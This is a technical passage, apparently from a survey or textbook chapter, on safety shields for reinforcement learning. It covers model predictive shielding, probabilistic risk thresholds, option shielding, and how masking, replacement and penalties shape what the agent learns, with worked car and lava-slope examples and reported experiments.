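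The shield usually needs much less computation than these maximums. It first simulates what the agent would do on its own, and searches for alternatives only if that leads to an unsafe state. It also keeps a record of unsafe paths from one step to the next.

The shield accepts an action if at least one of its possible futures is safe. Giacobbe and colleagues' formal definition and algorithm both require only one safe future, and Goodall and Belardinelli describe the method in the same way. The introduction to Giacobbe and colleagues' paper contradicts this by saying that the shield picks an action whose futures are all safe.

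If no action has a safe future, the agent takes the action it originally chose. This still satisfies the paper's definition of bounded safety, which requires an action with a safe future only when one exists, so an agent can satisfy the definition and still crash. Under this rule, the car that accelerated at 16 m would keep accelerating and hit the obstacle at 12.8 m/s, whereas braking at the second decision would have reduced the impact to 3.7 m/s.

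### Sampling futures instead of searching them

Goodall and Belardinelli avoid the exponential search by asking a different question: how likely is the agent to stay safe up to the horizon if it follows its current policy? The shield simulates the agent's policy many times from the current state and counts the safe runs. If the estimated probability of staying safe is too low, a backup policy takes over. To get an estimate that is within $\varepsilon$ of the true probability, with confidence $1-\delta$, it needs

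$$m\ \ge\ \frac{1}{2\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

simulated runs, assuming that the object model is exact. The number of runs depends on neither the number of actions nor the horizon, although longer runs take longer to simulate. With $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ both at 0.05, 738 runs are enough.

That precision is too coarse for rare accidents. If the agent's policy leads to a crash once in a thousand runs, a set of 738 simulations will contain no crash almost half the time. Goodall and Belardinelli also run their simulations in a learned latent model, which adds further errors, and they don't claim the strict guarantee of the original shields.

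### Simulating the emergency stop

To find out whether accelerating is safe, it isn't necessary to consider every way of driving on afterwards. It's enough to know that the brakes could still stop the car in time. Bastani (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, turned this into a general method. The shield simulates the candidate action for one step and then simulates the backup policy for up to $N$ steps:

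```
accept_by_backup(state, action, N):
    x = model(state, action)
    repeat N times:
        if x is in invariant_set:
            return true
        if x is unsafe:
            return false
        x = model(x, backup(x))
    return false
```

The invariant set contains states from which the backup policy is known to keep the agent safe forever. For the car, these are the states in which it has stopped before reaching the obstacle. Bastani calls a state recoverable if the backup policy takes the agent from that state to the invariant set within the allowed number of steps, without passing through an unsafe state.

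When the car is moving at 10 m/s and is 16 m from the obstacle, the shield rejects accelerating because the simulated run, shown in the table, ends in a crash. It accepts coasting because, after half a second of coasting, four steps of braking stop the car with 1 m to spare.

Unlike the look-ahead search, this procedure returns false when it runs out of steps. If $N$ is too small, the shield becomes more conservative but stays safe. With $N=3$, for instance, the simulated car is still moving when the check ends, so the shield rejects coasting and brakes. Bastani points out that the check can also have a time limit and return false when time is up. A slow computer then reduces progress somewhat without compromising safety, as long as the time limit leaves enough time to act.

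The safety proof uses the same induction as before, with the recoverable states replacing the safe set. An accepted action leads to a recoverable state because the shield has just checked it, and after a rejection the backup policy follows a route already known to be safe. The shield returns control to the agent as soon as one of the agent's proposals passes the check, even if the emergency stop isn't complete.

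The computation per decision grows in proportion to $N$. For the car at 30 m/s, checking whether it may accelerate takes 14 simulated steps, whereas the look-ahead search might have to go through millions of sequences. The shield also has to account only for obstacles that are present now, not ones the robot may never encounter. Bastani assumes that the robot's equations of motion are known and that its sensors locate the obstacles accurately.

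The drawback is that the shield tests only one backup policy. On a straight road with a stationary obstacle, this makes no difference, because no manoeuvre keeps the car further from the obstacle than full braking. But if there is a free lane beside the obstacle, a car too close to stop may still be able to steer around it. A shield whose backup policy only brakes will reject every action that relies on steering, so the recoverable states are only part of the safe set.

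### Building a backup policy

Bastani builds the backup policy from two parts. One keeps the robot at a safe resting point, such as a walking robot standing upright or a quadcopter hovering in place. The other, called the recovery policy, is meant to bring the robot to that point. The recovery policy needs no proof that it works, because the shield simulates it before relying on it, so it can even be a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. A poor recovery policy makes the shield reject more actions but doesn't make the shield unsafe.

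The resting point does need a proof, which is harder when the robot doesn't stay there by itself. Bastani's test problem is the cart-pole, a cart that moves left and right to balance a pole hinged on top of it. The slightest disturbance topples an upright pole, so the backup policy has to keep correcting it. Bastani uses a standard feedback controller and computes a region around the upright position that the controller provably never leaves. This computation requires polynomial equations of motion, and the cart-pole's aren't polynomial, so Bastani uses a close polynomial approximation. He acknowledges that the theoretical guarantee is then lost, but he expects the system to be safe in practice.

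The task was to move the cart to the right while keeping the pole within 0.15 radians, or about 9 degrees, of vertical. Bastani trained both the agent and the recovery policy on runs of 200 steps, and set $N$ to 100. On runs of the same length, the agent was always safe even without the shield, and the shield only reduced the distance it covered. On runs of 1,000 steps, the unshielded agent still travelled far, but almost none of the states it visited were safe. The shielded agent was always safe. When Bastani removed the recovery policy, the cart hardly moved, because the shield never let it leave the region around the resting point.

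*RECREG* (2026) trains the backup policy alongside the agent. The agent may act freely as long as the current state is in the set from which the backup policy is likely to stay safe. That set is an estimate that improves with training, so the shield can wrongly allow an unsafe action early on. By contrast, the agent's safety in Bastani's method never depends on how well the recovery policy has learned its task.

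### Planning a way around

An emergency stop is safe, but it can leave the agent stuck. If the goal lies behind an obstacle and the agent keeps proposing to drive straight at it, the shield will keep braking. Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, keep Bastani's check but change what happens after a rejection:

```
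choose_action(state):
    a = agent(state)
    if accept_by_backup(state, a, N):
        return a
    plan = best n-step plan through recoverable states
    if the planner found a plan:
        return first action of plan
    return backup(state)
```

The planner looks for the sequence of actions that maximises

$$\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\gamma^i r_i+\gamma^n Q(s_n,a_n).$$

The sum is the total reward over the next $n$ steps. The last term is the agent's estimate of the reward it can collect after that, so the planner can take a distant goal into account without simulating every step needed to reach it. If the estimate is wrong, the plan may be poor, but it still passes only through states from which the emergency stop works. The shield carries out only the first action of the plan and then checks the agent's next proposal.

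Banerjee and colleagues compared the two methods on eight tasks with moving obstacles. In the hardest, two thick circular walls rotate around the goal, and the agent has to pass through a small opening in each. When an agent that can accelerate in any direction approached the first opening, the standard shield pushed it back, and in most runs the agent still couldn't get past the first wall by the end of training. The planner reduced the number of interventions on this task from 239.8 to 24.2 per episode and raised the average return from −0.9 to 13.0. For a two-wheeled robot among circling obstacles, interventions fell much less, from 144.9 to 105.2.

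The paper gives averages of 24.7 interventions per episode with the planner and 124.1 without it. These don't match its results for the individual tasks, which average 21.3 and 90.4. The task averages do match the 76% reduction that Banerjee and colleagues report in their introduction.

They also prove that, with enough planning time, the reward lost through interventions shrinks in proportion to $\gamma^n$ as the planning horizon $n$ grows. This guarantee is weak at the five-step horizon they use, because $\gamma^5$ is still 0.95 for a typical discount factor of 0.99. In the experiments on the task with the thick walls, planning one step ahead worked badly, while horizons of five and nine eventually led to the same performance.

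Planning took an average of 0.4 seconds each time the shield intervened, with unoptimised code on a single processor core. That would take most of the half-second the car has between decisions. The method also needs an exact, deterministic model of everything that moves. In the wall task, the shield's model includes each wall's current angle and how it will rotate.

### Combining the lookup with look-ahead

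Look-ahead can also help a shield that already has a safe set. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) uses the one-step lookup to keep the agent safe and look-ahead to choose among the safe actions. Dyna-Q is a learning algorithm that keeps a table of the estimated value of each action in each state and improves it using both real experience and experience simulated with a model.

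The shield designed by Jin and colleagues first checks whether the agent's policy stays within the safe set for the next $N$ steps. If so, the agent proceeds. Otherwise, the shield copies the part of the value table that covers the nearby states and simulates many steps from randomly chosen states among them. Whenever a simulated action is unsafe, the shield replaces it with the safe action it would impose in reality. The copied table then shows which actions are worth taking with the shield in place. The agent chooses an action from this table, and the one-step lookup checks it before the agent acts. The safety proof relies only on that last check, so errors in the simulated values affect performance but not safety. The method requires a safe set and a fallback controller supplied in advance.

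Jin and colleagues trained an agent on a small grid and then placed new obstacles across the route it had learned. Without a shield, the agent collided with them. A shield that replaced every unsafe action with stopping kept the agent safe but left it standing in front of the obstacles indefinitely. With $N=0$, the agent was still going round in a loop after 30 steps. With $N=1$, it found a way around without any retraining. Its routes, averaged over several starting positions, were about 6% longer than the shortest possible, partly because the method includes random safe actions to help the agent escape from loops.

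In a second test, a gate on the learned route stayed closed until the third step. The simple shield did best here because it stopped at the gate and waited, which happened to be the right choice. The predictive shield's routes were again about 6% longer than the optimum. Jin and colleagues point out that if the gate stayed closed until the seventh step or later, going around would be better, but the simple shield would still wait.

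The method is slow for such small grids. On the grid with new obstacles, each step took 1.15 seconds with $N=1$ and 1.76 seconds with $N=2$, although neither grid in the study has more than 49 cells. Obstacles that move freely would slow it further, because a hard guarantee must cover every cell they could reach. An obstacle that can move one cell per step could be in any of 25 cells after three steps, which is more than half of either grid.

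## Objects that behave randomly or adversarially

A pedestrian on the pavement could step into the road at any moment but usually doesn't. A worst-case shield forbids any action that could lead to a collision, however unlikely, so a self-driving car would have to slow almost to a standstill beside every pedestrian. A probabilistic shield allows an action if the risk of a collision is small enough. The car can then keep moving, but someone has to find the probabilities, usually by estimating them from data, and decide how much risk to accept.

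### A slippery slope

Suppose a robot is on a slope above a pool of lava. Row 1 is next to the lava, rows 2 and 3 are further up, and row 4 is a dry path. At each step the robot can climb one row, walk along its row, or step down one row. On the dry path every move works. The other three rows are slippery, so a move works with probability 0.9, and otherwise the robot slides down one row.

The worst-case shield runs the removal procedure. It removes row 1 first, because every move from there can end in the lava. It then removes row 2, because the robot can slide from there into row 1, and row 3, because the robot can slide from there into row 2. Only the dry path remains, so the robot never reaches a goal on the slope. This is far too cautious, since a robot that steps down to row 3 and then climbs until it is back on the path ends up in the lava only about once in 820 attempts. The worst-case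 shield also gives no guidance to a robot that is already on the slope, because it treats climbing and stepping down as equally unsafe.

The probabilistic shield blocks too few actions if the slides aren't random. Suppose an opponent can choose when to push the robot. Three pushes in a row take the robot from row 3 into the lava. Three random slides in a row happen only once in a thousand tries, so a shield that assumes the slides are random would let the robot move along row 3, even though the opponent could push it three times in a row.

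Some environments include both random events and opponents. Pranger and Könighofer model them as stochastic multiplayer games, in which some outcomes follow fixed probabilities and an opponent chooses the others so as to harm the agent.

### The risk of an action

The risk of an action is the lowest achievable probability of reaching an unsafe state after taking it. To compute it, let $V_k(s)$ be the lowest achievable probability of reaching an unsafe state from $s$ within $k$ steps. It is 1 for unsafe states. For all other states, $V_0(s)=0$ and

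$$V_k(s)=\min_a\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V_{k-1}(s'),$$

where $P(s'\mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$. With a look-ahead horizon of $h$ steps, the risk of an action is

$$\text{risk}(s,a)=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V_{h-1}(s').$$

This repeated calculation, called value iteration, is a standard method of probabilistic model checking, which computes such probabilities automatically from a model. In the first round on the slope, row 1 gets a value of 10%, since even climbing fails one time in ten. In the second round, row 2 gets 1%, the probability of sliding twice. In the third, row 3 gets 0.1%, and row 1 rises to 10.9% because the calculation now includes the chance of climbing to row 2 and then sliding back twice. The values for rows 1, 2 and 3 settle at 11.1%, 1.22% and 0.12%.

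The risk estimates approach their limits from below, so stopping the calculation too early understates the risk. By default, Pranger and Könighofer's software uses algorithms that rule out this error. When an opponent moves, the calculation uses the highest risk among the opponent's options.

With an unlimited horizon, the actions on the slope have these risks:

| Row | Climb | Walk along | Step down | Allowed if risk is at most 1% | Allowed if risk is at most twice the lowest |
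|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (dry) | – | 0% | 0.12% | walk, step down | walk |
| 3 | 0.12% | 0.23% | 1.22% | climb, walk | climb, walk |
| 2 | 1.22% | 2.21% | 11.1% | none | climb, walk |
| 1 | 11.1% | 20.0% | 100% | none | climb, walk |

### Absolute and relative thresholds

An absolute threshold compares each risk with a fixed number. With a threshold of 1%, the shield lets the robot use row 3 but not step down to row 2, which keeps it a minimum distance from the lava. With a threshold of 0.1%, the shield does not let the robot leave the dry path.

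If the robot slides to row 2 anyway, no action meets the 1% threshold. Pranger and Könighofer's shield then falls back on the least risky action, which is climbing. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also allows actions whose risk is within a chosen margin of the lowest risk.

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, avoid the problem with a relative threshold. Their shield allows an action $a$ if

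$$\delta\cdot\text{risk}(s,a)\ \le\ \min_{a'}\text{risk}(s,a').$$

The shield permits only the safest actions when $\delta=1$ and every action when $\delta=0$. The last column of the table uses $\delta=0.5$. The safest action is always permitted, so the robot always has at least one action it can take.

The relative threshold has odd effects at both ends of the slope. In row 1 it lets the robot walk along the edge of the lava at a risk of 20%, because even climbing has a risk of 11.1%. On the dry path it forbids stepping down at a risk of 0.12%, because walking along the path has no risk and the threshold, which is twice that risk, is therefore zero. The relative shield is as strict as the worst-case one wherever a risk-free action exists.

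Jansen and colleagues also discuss a stricter rating, which assumes that the agent makes the worst choices after the action. A limit on that rating would hold whatever the agent did next, but they warn that it can leave the agent with no permitted action. On the slope, it would rate every action at 100%, even walking along the dry path, because the robot could later walk into the lava.

### Pac-Man and the warehouse

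Jansen and colleagues tested their relative shield on *Pac-Man*, in which the player collects dots in a maze while ghosts chase the player. The shield's model contains the positions of the player and the ghosts, and the ghosts move with probabilities estimated from observed play. The model leaves out which dots the player has eaten, because that doesn't affect safety. For one maze, this reduced the model from about $10^{50}$ states to $10^{12}$.

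That is still too many to process at once, so they calculated the risk for each position and each ghost separately, then combined the results. They looked only 10 steps ahead. With an unlimited horizon, the probability of being caught is often 1 whatever the player does, so the shield couldn't use it to separate good moves from bad ones. Errors in the ghost model also build up over longer horizons.

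The agents trained for 300 games. Clearing the maze earned 500 points and being caught cost 500.

| Maze | Ghosts | Average score, no shield | Average score, shield | Games won, no shield | Games won, shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | −359.6 | 535.3 | 4% | 84% |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | −195.6 | 253.9 | 4% | 40% |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | −220.8 | −40.5 | 1% | 7% |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | −129.3 | 339.9 | 0% | 0% |

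In the largest maze, the shielded agent scored far better but still never won. Three or four ghosts can surround the player, and according to Jansen and colleagues, a ten-step horizon is too short to avoid this. Preparing the shield for that maze took five to six hours on one processor core.

In the second test, a forklift collected packages in a warehouse where other forklifts were working. The shield covered only the crossings nearest the exit, where traffic was heaviest. The agent completed 16% of its runs without the shield, 31% with two crossings shielded, and 71% with eight. The average score rose from −186 to 420.

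The learner in both tests was weak. It based its decisions on a few features, such as the distance to the nearest dot and whether a ghost was one step away, so a better learner might have gained less from the shield. The shield lowered $\delta$ whenever the agent stopped making progress, so the experiments don't test a fixed limit on risk.

### From one step to a whole run

A limit of 1% per step sounds strict, but over 100 independent steps it permits a total risk of

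$$1-0.99^{100}\approx 63\%.$$

The same thing happens on the slope under the absolute threshold of 1%. A step along row 3 has a risk of 0.23%, so the shield allows it every time, and after a slide it makes the robot climb back to row 3. Each step has about a 0.11% chance of starting a slide that ends in the lava before the robot gets back. The rest of the 0.23% is the risk of returning to the dry path, which this robot keeps delaying. The total risk is about 10% after 100 steps along row 3 and about two thirds after 1,000. The shield's calculation assumes that the robot will take the safest actions from the next step on, but this robot keeps walking along row 3.

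*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* uses a shield that considers only the current state and ignores the risk the agent has already taken. The paper accepts this limitation to keep the computation manageable.

One remedy is to limit the total risk over a run. *RECREG* gives each step its own limit and proves that if these limits add up to at most $\varepsilon$, the whole run stays safe with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. The proof requires a backup policy that meets the overall limit from the start. For a total of 1%, the steps could get limits of 0.5%, 0.25%, 0.125% and so on. From the fourth step on, the limit would be too small for the robot to leave the dry path.

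*ProSh* (2025) includes a risk budget in the state, so that decisions can depend on how much of the budget is left. Its guarantee depends on how accurately a neural network estimates risk, and its theory covers only deterministic environments, so it doesn't apply to the slope.

### What a shield can't know

Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, study limits on the risk of a whole run. They prove that for any $\delta$ and any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is an environment where the relative shield allows a choice that makes the limit impossible to meet, and another where it blocks a choice even though no behaviour could exceed the limit.

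Part of the trouble is that the shield has no memory. Suppose a robot faces two hazards that it can avoid and then a third that it can't, each with a 10% chance of destroying it, and the limit is 20%. Accepting one of the avoidable hazards gives a total risk of 19%, and accepting both gives 27.1%. At the second hazard, the right decision therefore depends on what the robot did at the first. (The paper's introduction uses this environment with a limit of 10%, which doesn't fit the probabilities in its later example. A limit of 20% does.)

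A running total solves this case. After each choice, the shield adds up how much riskier the robot's choices have been than the safest ones, and allows the latest choice only if

$$\sum_{k=0}^{t}\Pr(h_k)\,\big(\text{risk}(s_k,a_k)-V(s_k)\big)\ \le\ \nu-V(s_0).$$

Here $\nu$ is the limit for the whole run, $V$ is the lowest achievable risk with an unlimited horizon, and $\Pr(h_k)$ is the probability of the path taken up to step $k$. In the example, the right-hand side is 0.1. The first hazard uses up 0.09 and the second would add 0.081, so the shield blocks the second hazard. Heck and colleagues call this the optimistic shield.

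The optimistic shield assumes that the robot would have behaved as safely as possible on every path it didn't take. Suppose a coin toss sends the robot into a left or a right room, each with a safe door and a door into lava, and the limit on risk is 50%. A robot that would use the lava door in only one of the rooms meets the limit exactly, but one that would use it in both is certain to be destroyed. When the robot tries to use the lava door in one room, the shield can't determine what it would have done in the other. The shield assumes it would have used the safe door there, so it allows the lava door in both rooms, and the total risk can reach 100%.

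Blocking the lava door in the left room would interfere with a robot that meets the limit, but allowing it in both rooms would break the limit. Heck and colleagues conclude that in this environment no shield can both keep every robot within the limit and leave alone every robot that already meets it. They construct such an environment for every limit strictly between 0 and 1. Other environments may not have this conflict, and it never arises when the limit is exactly 0, because the original worst-case shield does both.

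A shield can still guarantee the limit by fixing in advance which risky actions it allows, for example the lava door on the left but never the one on the right. The online shield of Heck and colleagues builds up its list of allowed actions during operation, starting with only the safest. When the agent proposes a riskier action, the shield blocks it, then allows it from the next episode on if the worst behaviour permitted by the longer list would still meet the limit. The shield has to wait because updating the list during an episode would give the robot permission for the lava door whichever room it was in.

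The table compares the shields in small simulated tasks, using agents trained to maximise reward without regard to safety. Each cell gives the probability of reaching an unsafe state, followed by the share of choices the shield allowed. The per-step shield allows an action if its risk is within a fixed amount of the lowest available risk.

| Task and limit | No shield | Worst-case shield | Per-step shield | Online shield |
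|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power management, 1% | 47.9% | 0%; 77.1% | 47.9%; about 100% | 1.0%; 79.0% |
| Small drone delivery, 5% | 24.0% | 0%; 20.7% | 0.1%; 21.1% | 4.9%; 25.4% |
| Small drone delivery, 20% | 24.0% | 0%; 20.7% | 24.0%; about 100% | 16.0%; 53.8% |
| Large drone delivery, 20% | 91.2% | 0%; 16.0% | 13.9%; 91.5% | 19.7%; 73.3% |

The per-step shield often behaved either like the worst-case shield or like no shield. In the large drone task it worked better than the online shield, but nothing guaranteed that it would. The original relative shield blocked every risky choice in all these tasks, whatever the value of $\delta$, because each task could be completed without risk.

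The online shield's guarantee requires complete knowledge of the transition probabilities. The largest task had only about 87,000 states. The shield also has to store the agent's history. Heck and colleagues tested a version without this memory, which was safe but in many cases blocked considerably more actions.

### A model taken from the environment itself

Pranger and Könighofer's software generates models with the correct transition probabilities for its own grid worlds, a collection called *MiniGridSafe*. The experiments therefore show how well shielding works when its most demanding assumption, that these probabilities are correct, holds.

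On the slippery tiles beside the lava, the agent slips north or south with probability 0.1, depending on how the tile tilts. Pranger and Könighofer trained agents with shields at absolute thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, and without a shield, five times each. The risk calculation had no horizon, so it covered any later fall into the lava. At both thresholds, the shielded agents earned high rewards early in training and had few violations, unlike the unshielded agents. The results are averaged curves without final counts, so they don't show how closely the number of falls matched the thresholds. Some falls are expected because each threshold applies to one action at a time.

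In the second environment, the agent has to reach a goal without being caught by a patrolling opponent, and receives 1 for reaching the goal, −1 for being caught and −0.01 for every step. The threshold was 0, so the shield allowed only actions after which the opponent could never force a capture. Over five runs, the shielded agents quickly learned to reach the goal and avoided the opponent. The unshielded agents' reward stayed low, and they were still getting caught at the end of training.

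The opponent was following a fixed patrol route, but the shield treated it as a hunter. The agent could still reach the goal in this grid despite the extra caution. It might not be able to in a narrow corridor, because a hunter could block a passage that the patrol leaves open most of the time. A threshold of 0 also prevents risk from accumulating over many steps, because each allowed step adds zero risk.

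### Behaviours that last many steps

Some agents choose among longer behaviours, called options in reinforcement learning, such as "drive to the next intersection". The agent chooses again only when the current option ends, so checking just its first step is of little use if the pedestrians are at the far end of the street.

Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, rate the whole behaviour. They start with hand-written rules that give the probability that a single action is safe, based on what sensors detect in the neighbouring cells. The safety of an option $o$ is the expected product of these probabilities over all its steps:

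$$P(\text{safe}\mid s,o)=\mathbb{E}\left[\prod_{t=0}^{T-1}P(\text{safe}\mid s_t,a_t)\right],$$

where $T$ is the number of steps until the option ends. If each of ten steps is 99% safe, the option is about 90% safe, so the rating includes the accumulation that a step-by-step check misses.

A neural network learns to estimate the expectation from experience, because calculating it directly would require a model of how the world changes. After each step, the network's estimate for the current state moves towards the safety of that step multiplied by its estimate for the rest of the option. If every option ends within $N$ steps, the exact version of this calculation reaches the correct answer after at most $N$ rounds, but the learned version has no such guarantee.

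The shield multiplies the probability of choosing each option by its estimated safety, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1, instead of blocking any options. If an agent is equally likely to choose an option that is 90% safe and one that is 10% safe, the shield changes those probabilities to 90% and 10%. The probability of an unsafe outcome falls from 50% to 18%, which is still far higher than a designer would accept. The shield has no effect when every option is equally dangerous.

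Ascari and colleagues tested option shielding on two city maps, with ten training runs of 500,000 steps per method. On the smaller map, the agent had to repeat its previous move with probability 0.3, as if it had momentum, so it couldn't be sure of stopping in front of pedestrians. Compared with a shield that checked one action at a time, option shielding reduced violations by 75% when the network learned during the run, and by 98% when it had been trained beforehand. The 98% figure depends on a separate phase of data collection, so the 75% figure is the better guide for an agent that has to learn while it operates.

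The larger map had a forbidden zone, and pedestrians blocked the shortest route in about half the episodes. Agents that chose single actions never learned to reach the goal. Among the agents that learned to reach it, those using option shielding with a network trained during the run had 87% fewer violations than those using unshielded options and 83% fewer than those using a method that limits average cost.

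In both tests, the safety rules were correct, the sensors had no noise, and the designers had supplied the options. The rating also covers only what happens during an option. A drive to an intersection counts as safe even if every street leading on from there is dangerous, so the method can still lead an agent into the kind of dead end that a safe set would exclude.

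## How blocking actions changes what the agent learns

A shield keeps the agent away from unsafe states, but it also changes the data the agent learns from. Suppose the car is moving at 10 m/s with a gap of 16 m, and the agent proposes to accelerate. The shield brakes instead, and half a second later the agent receives the reward for braking. Depending on how the designer records this step, the agent may learn to avoid accelerating here, learn nothing about it, or learn that accelerating is as good as braking.

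### Masking, replacement and projection

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) surveys 47 papers on methods with hard safety guarantees and sorts them by how they change the action. Masking is pre-shielding, while replacement and projection are kinds of post-shielding. Replacement substitutes a fixed emergency action or a random safe one, and projection substitutes the safe action closest to the one the agent proposed.

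The methods lead to different behaviour even with the same agent and safe set. Suppose that at 10 m/s and 16 m, only accelerating is unsafe, and the agent accelerates with probability 60%, coasts with probability 30% and brakes with probability 10%.

| Method | Car coasts | Car brakes |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | 75% | 25% |
| Replacement by braking | 30% | 70% |
| Replacement by a random safe action | 60% | 40% |
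| Projection onto the nearest safe action | 90% | 10% |

Masking divides the probability of each safe action by the total probability of all safe actions:

$$\pi_m(a\mid s)=\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\sum_{b\ \text{safe}}\pi(b\mid s)}.$$

Coasting therefore stays three times as likely as braking, as in the original policy. Hunt and colleagues warn that this rescaling may still interfere with training, because the agent no longer acts according to the probabilities it learned. This is mainly a problem when the learning algorithm doesn't account for the mask.

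Q-learning, which estimates the long-run value $Q(s,a)$ of each action in each state, needs the mask in its updates too. After each step it moves its estimate towards

$$r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a'),$$

and the maximum has to run over the permitted actions only. Otherwise, if a forbidden action starts with an estimate that is too high, the agent never gets to correct it, and the error spreads to every state that leads there.

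With a continuous pedal, projection can use up the car's entire stopping margin of 6 m. If any acceleration between −5 and 2 m/s² is possible, the highest safe value at 10 m/s with a 16 m gap is about 0.87 m/s², so projection turns a proposal of 2 into 0.87. Half a second later, the car needs all of the remaining gap to stop, and the shield can permit only full braking until it does. Krasowski and colleagues had this problem in their experiments, where hardly any safe actions were left after a few unsafe proposals in a row. Small numerical errors could also leave the projection without a solution. They suggest projecting to a point slightly inside the permitted range.

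They found no existing method for masking continuous actions, so they proposed one that rescales the agent's full range of actions to fit the permitted range. The method requires both ranges to have the same centre, so the car's permitted range of −5 to 0.87 would have to shrink to −3.87 to 0.87, which excludes full braking. When full braking is the only safe action, no suitable range exists.

### Which action gets the credit

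After a replacement, there are two actions to account for, the one the agent proposed and the one the car carried out. Suppose that at 16 m coasting is worth 8 in the long run and braking 5, and that the shield replaces accelerating with braking. The designer can update the agent in four ways:

| Update after the replacement | Value the agent learns for accelerating |
|---|---|
| Credit the proposal with the reward received | 5 |
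| Do the same, but subtract a penalty of 2 | 3 |
| Update only the executed action | stays at its starting value |
| Update the executed action and penalise the proposal | 3 |

Crediting the proposed action gives values that are accurate while the shield is running, because proposing to accelerate does then lead to braking. At 16 m this does no harm, since coasting is worth more than accelerating or braking. But at 12 m the shield permits only braking, so all three proposals have the same outcome and the same value, and the agent has no reason to prefer braking.

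For this reason, Hunt and colleagues replace an unsafe action with a random safe one rather than a fixed substitute. They argue that the results of unsafe proposals then vary more, so the agent will probably learn to avoid them. Variation alone doesn't discourage a proposal if the agent maximises expected reward. The random choice helps because accelerating at 16 m is now worth 6.5, the average of coasting and braking, which is less than the 8 for coasting. At 12 m braking is the only safe action, so the substitute is still always braking, and the incentive disappears where the car is closest to danger.

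A penalty works there too. In principle it can be tiny, because the agent could have proposed braking itself and got the same outcome without the penalty. This makes it easier to set than a penalty for crashes, which has to outweigh whatever the agent gains by taking risks. In practice the learned values are approximate, and their errors can hide a tiny difference. Krasowski and colleagues found a simple constant penalty sufficient in their tests, but warn that in other tasks the penalty may need careful tuning, or the method could fail altogether.

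Updating only the executed action correctly records what braking does but gives the agent no information about accelerating. If the starting value for accelerating is 10, the agent will keep proposing it forever. A second difficulty is that on-policy algorithms, such as the widely used proximal policy optimization (PPO), assume that their data come from the agent's current policy. Off-policy algorithms such as Q-learning can also learn from actions that something else chose.

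Könighofer and colleagues advise tying the reward to the executed action, so that the agent doesn't associate the reward with the wrong action. Experiments by Krasowski and colleagues support this advice only for projection.

### A benchmark of the methods

Krasowski and colleagues compared the methods on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and holding a drone in place. The drone moves in a vertical plane and random disturbances push it around. They used continuous-action and discrete-action versions of PPO and three off-policy algorithms, with ten training runs for each combination. All methods used the same safe set.

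Every shielded agent stayed safe, while the unshielded agents still had violations after their learning had levelled off. On the drone task, replacing unsafe actions with random safe ones earned more reward on average than projection or masking. For both replacement and projection, penalising the proposed action gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions, and the shielded agents then did better than the average unshielded one. Updating on the executed action helped with projection but hurt with replacement, most clearly for PPO. Krasowski and colleagues think this is probably because replacement changes the action more, so the agent would rarely have chosen the executed action itself.

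Krasowski and colleagues recommend replacing unsafe actions and penalising the agent when this happens. They recommend updating the agent on the executed action only if the algorithm is off-policy. For discrete actions they also recommend masking, which performed well and is easy to implement. Masking had a weaker average on the drone, but this is weak evidence about masking in general because the masks were restricted to ranges with the same centre. It is less clear which action to substitute for an unsafe one. Krasowski and colleagues think random safe actions might outperform a fixed emergency action, but they also cite a test on energy management by Ceusters and colleagues in which the emergency action did better.

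### Taking the shield away

The agent whose proposals at 12 m all had the same value might settle on accelerating. This has no consequences during training, because the shield brakes every time. Without the shield, half a second later the car is moving at 11 m/s and needs 12.1 m to stop, but the obstacle is only 6.75 m away.

According to Alshiekh and colleagues, an agent penalised for proposing unsafe actions during training still needs the shield afterwards, because nothing guarantees that its final policy won't propose them. The agent may have visited some states too rarely to learn from the penalty. It has also never left the safe set, so it has no experience of returning to it.

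The intervention rate roughly measures how much an agent depends on its shield. If the shield still corrects 1% of the car's decisions, it makes 72 corrections an hour. A rate of zero in testing is better, but it covers only the situations that came up in the test.

### Why learning still converges

For some learning algorithms there is a proof that they find the best policy in any MDP, given enough experience. Such a proof survives the addition of a shield, because the shield and the environment together form another MDP. The action in this new MDP is the agent's proposal. If $\rho(b\mid s,a)$ is the probability that the shield executes $b$ when the agent proposes $a$, the new transition function is

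$$P'(s'\mid s,a)=\sum_b\rho(b\mid s,a)\,P(s'\mid s,b),$$

and the new reward is the same kind of average. For a safe proposal, $\rho$ puts all the probability on the proposal itself. With masking, the unsafe actions simply drop off the list. An algorithm that converges on every MDP therefore converges on this one as well.

The argument of Alshiekh and colleagues requires the replacement rule to stay fixed. The rule can be random and can depend on the state and on the agent's ranking of actions, but its probabilities mustn't change over time. Könighofer and colleagues state the same condition but also describe shields that relax their risk threshold as the agent improves. The argument doesn't apply while the threshold is changing, or to a learned shield that the designer switches on partway through training.

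The agent also has to observe whatever the shield's decisions depend on. The water tank's shield, for example, tracks the time since the valve last changed. At 50 litres, it lets the agent close the valve if the valve has been open for three seconds, and otherwise keeps it open. An agent that sees only the water level gets different results from the same action in what looks like the same state, so the process it experiences isn't Markov. Adding the time since the last change to the agent's observations solves this. The car's agent needs no extra observations, because its shield uses only distance and speed.

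Crediting the proposed action with the reward received matches the argument exactly, and a fixed penalty is also compatible because it only changes the reward function. The argument also requires a learner that converges. The standard convergence proofs for Q-learning cover agents that store values in a table and keep trying every action in every state, not the deep networks that most current agents use. A learner that does converge finds only the best policy the shield permits, and if the shield is conservative, a better safe policy may exist.

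### What Hunt and colleagues prove

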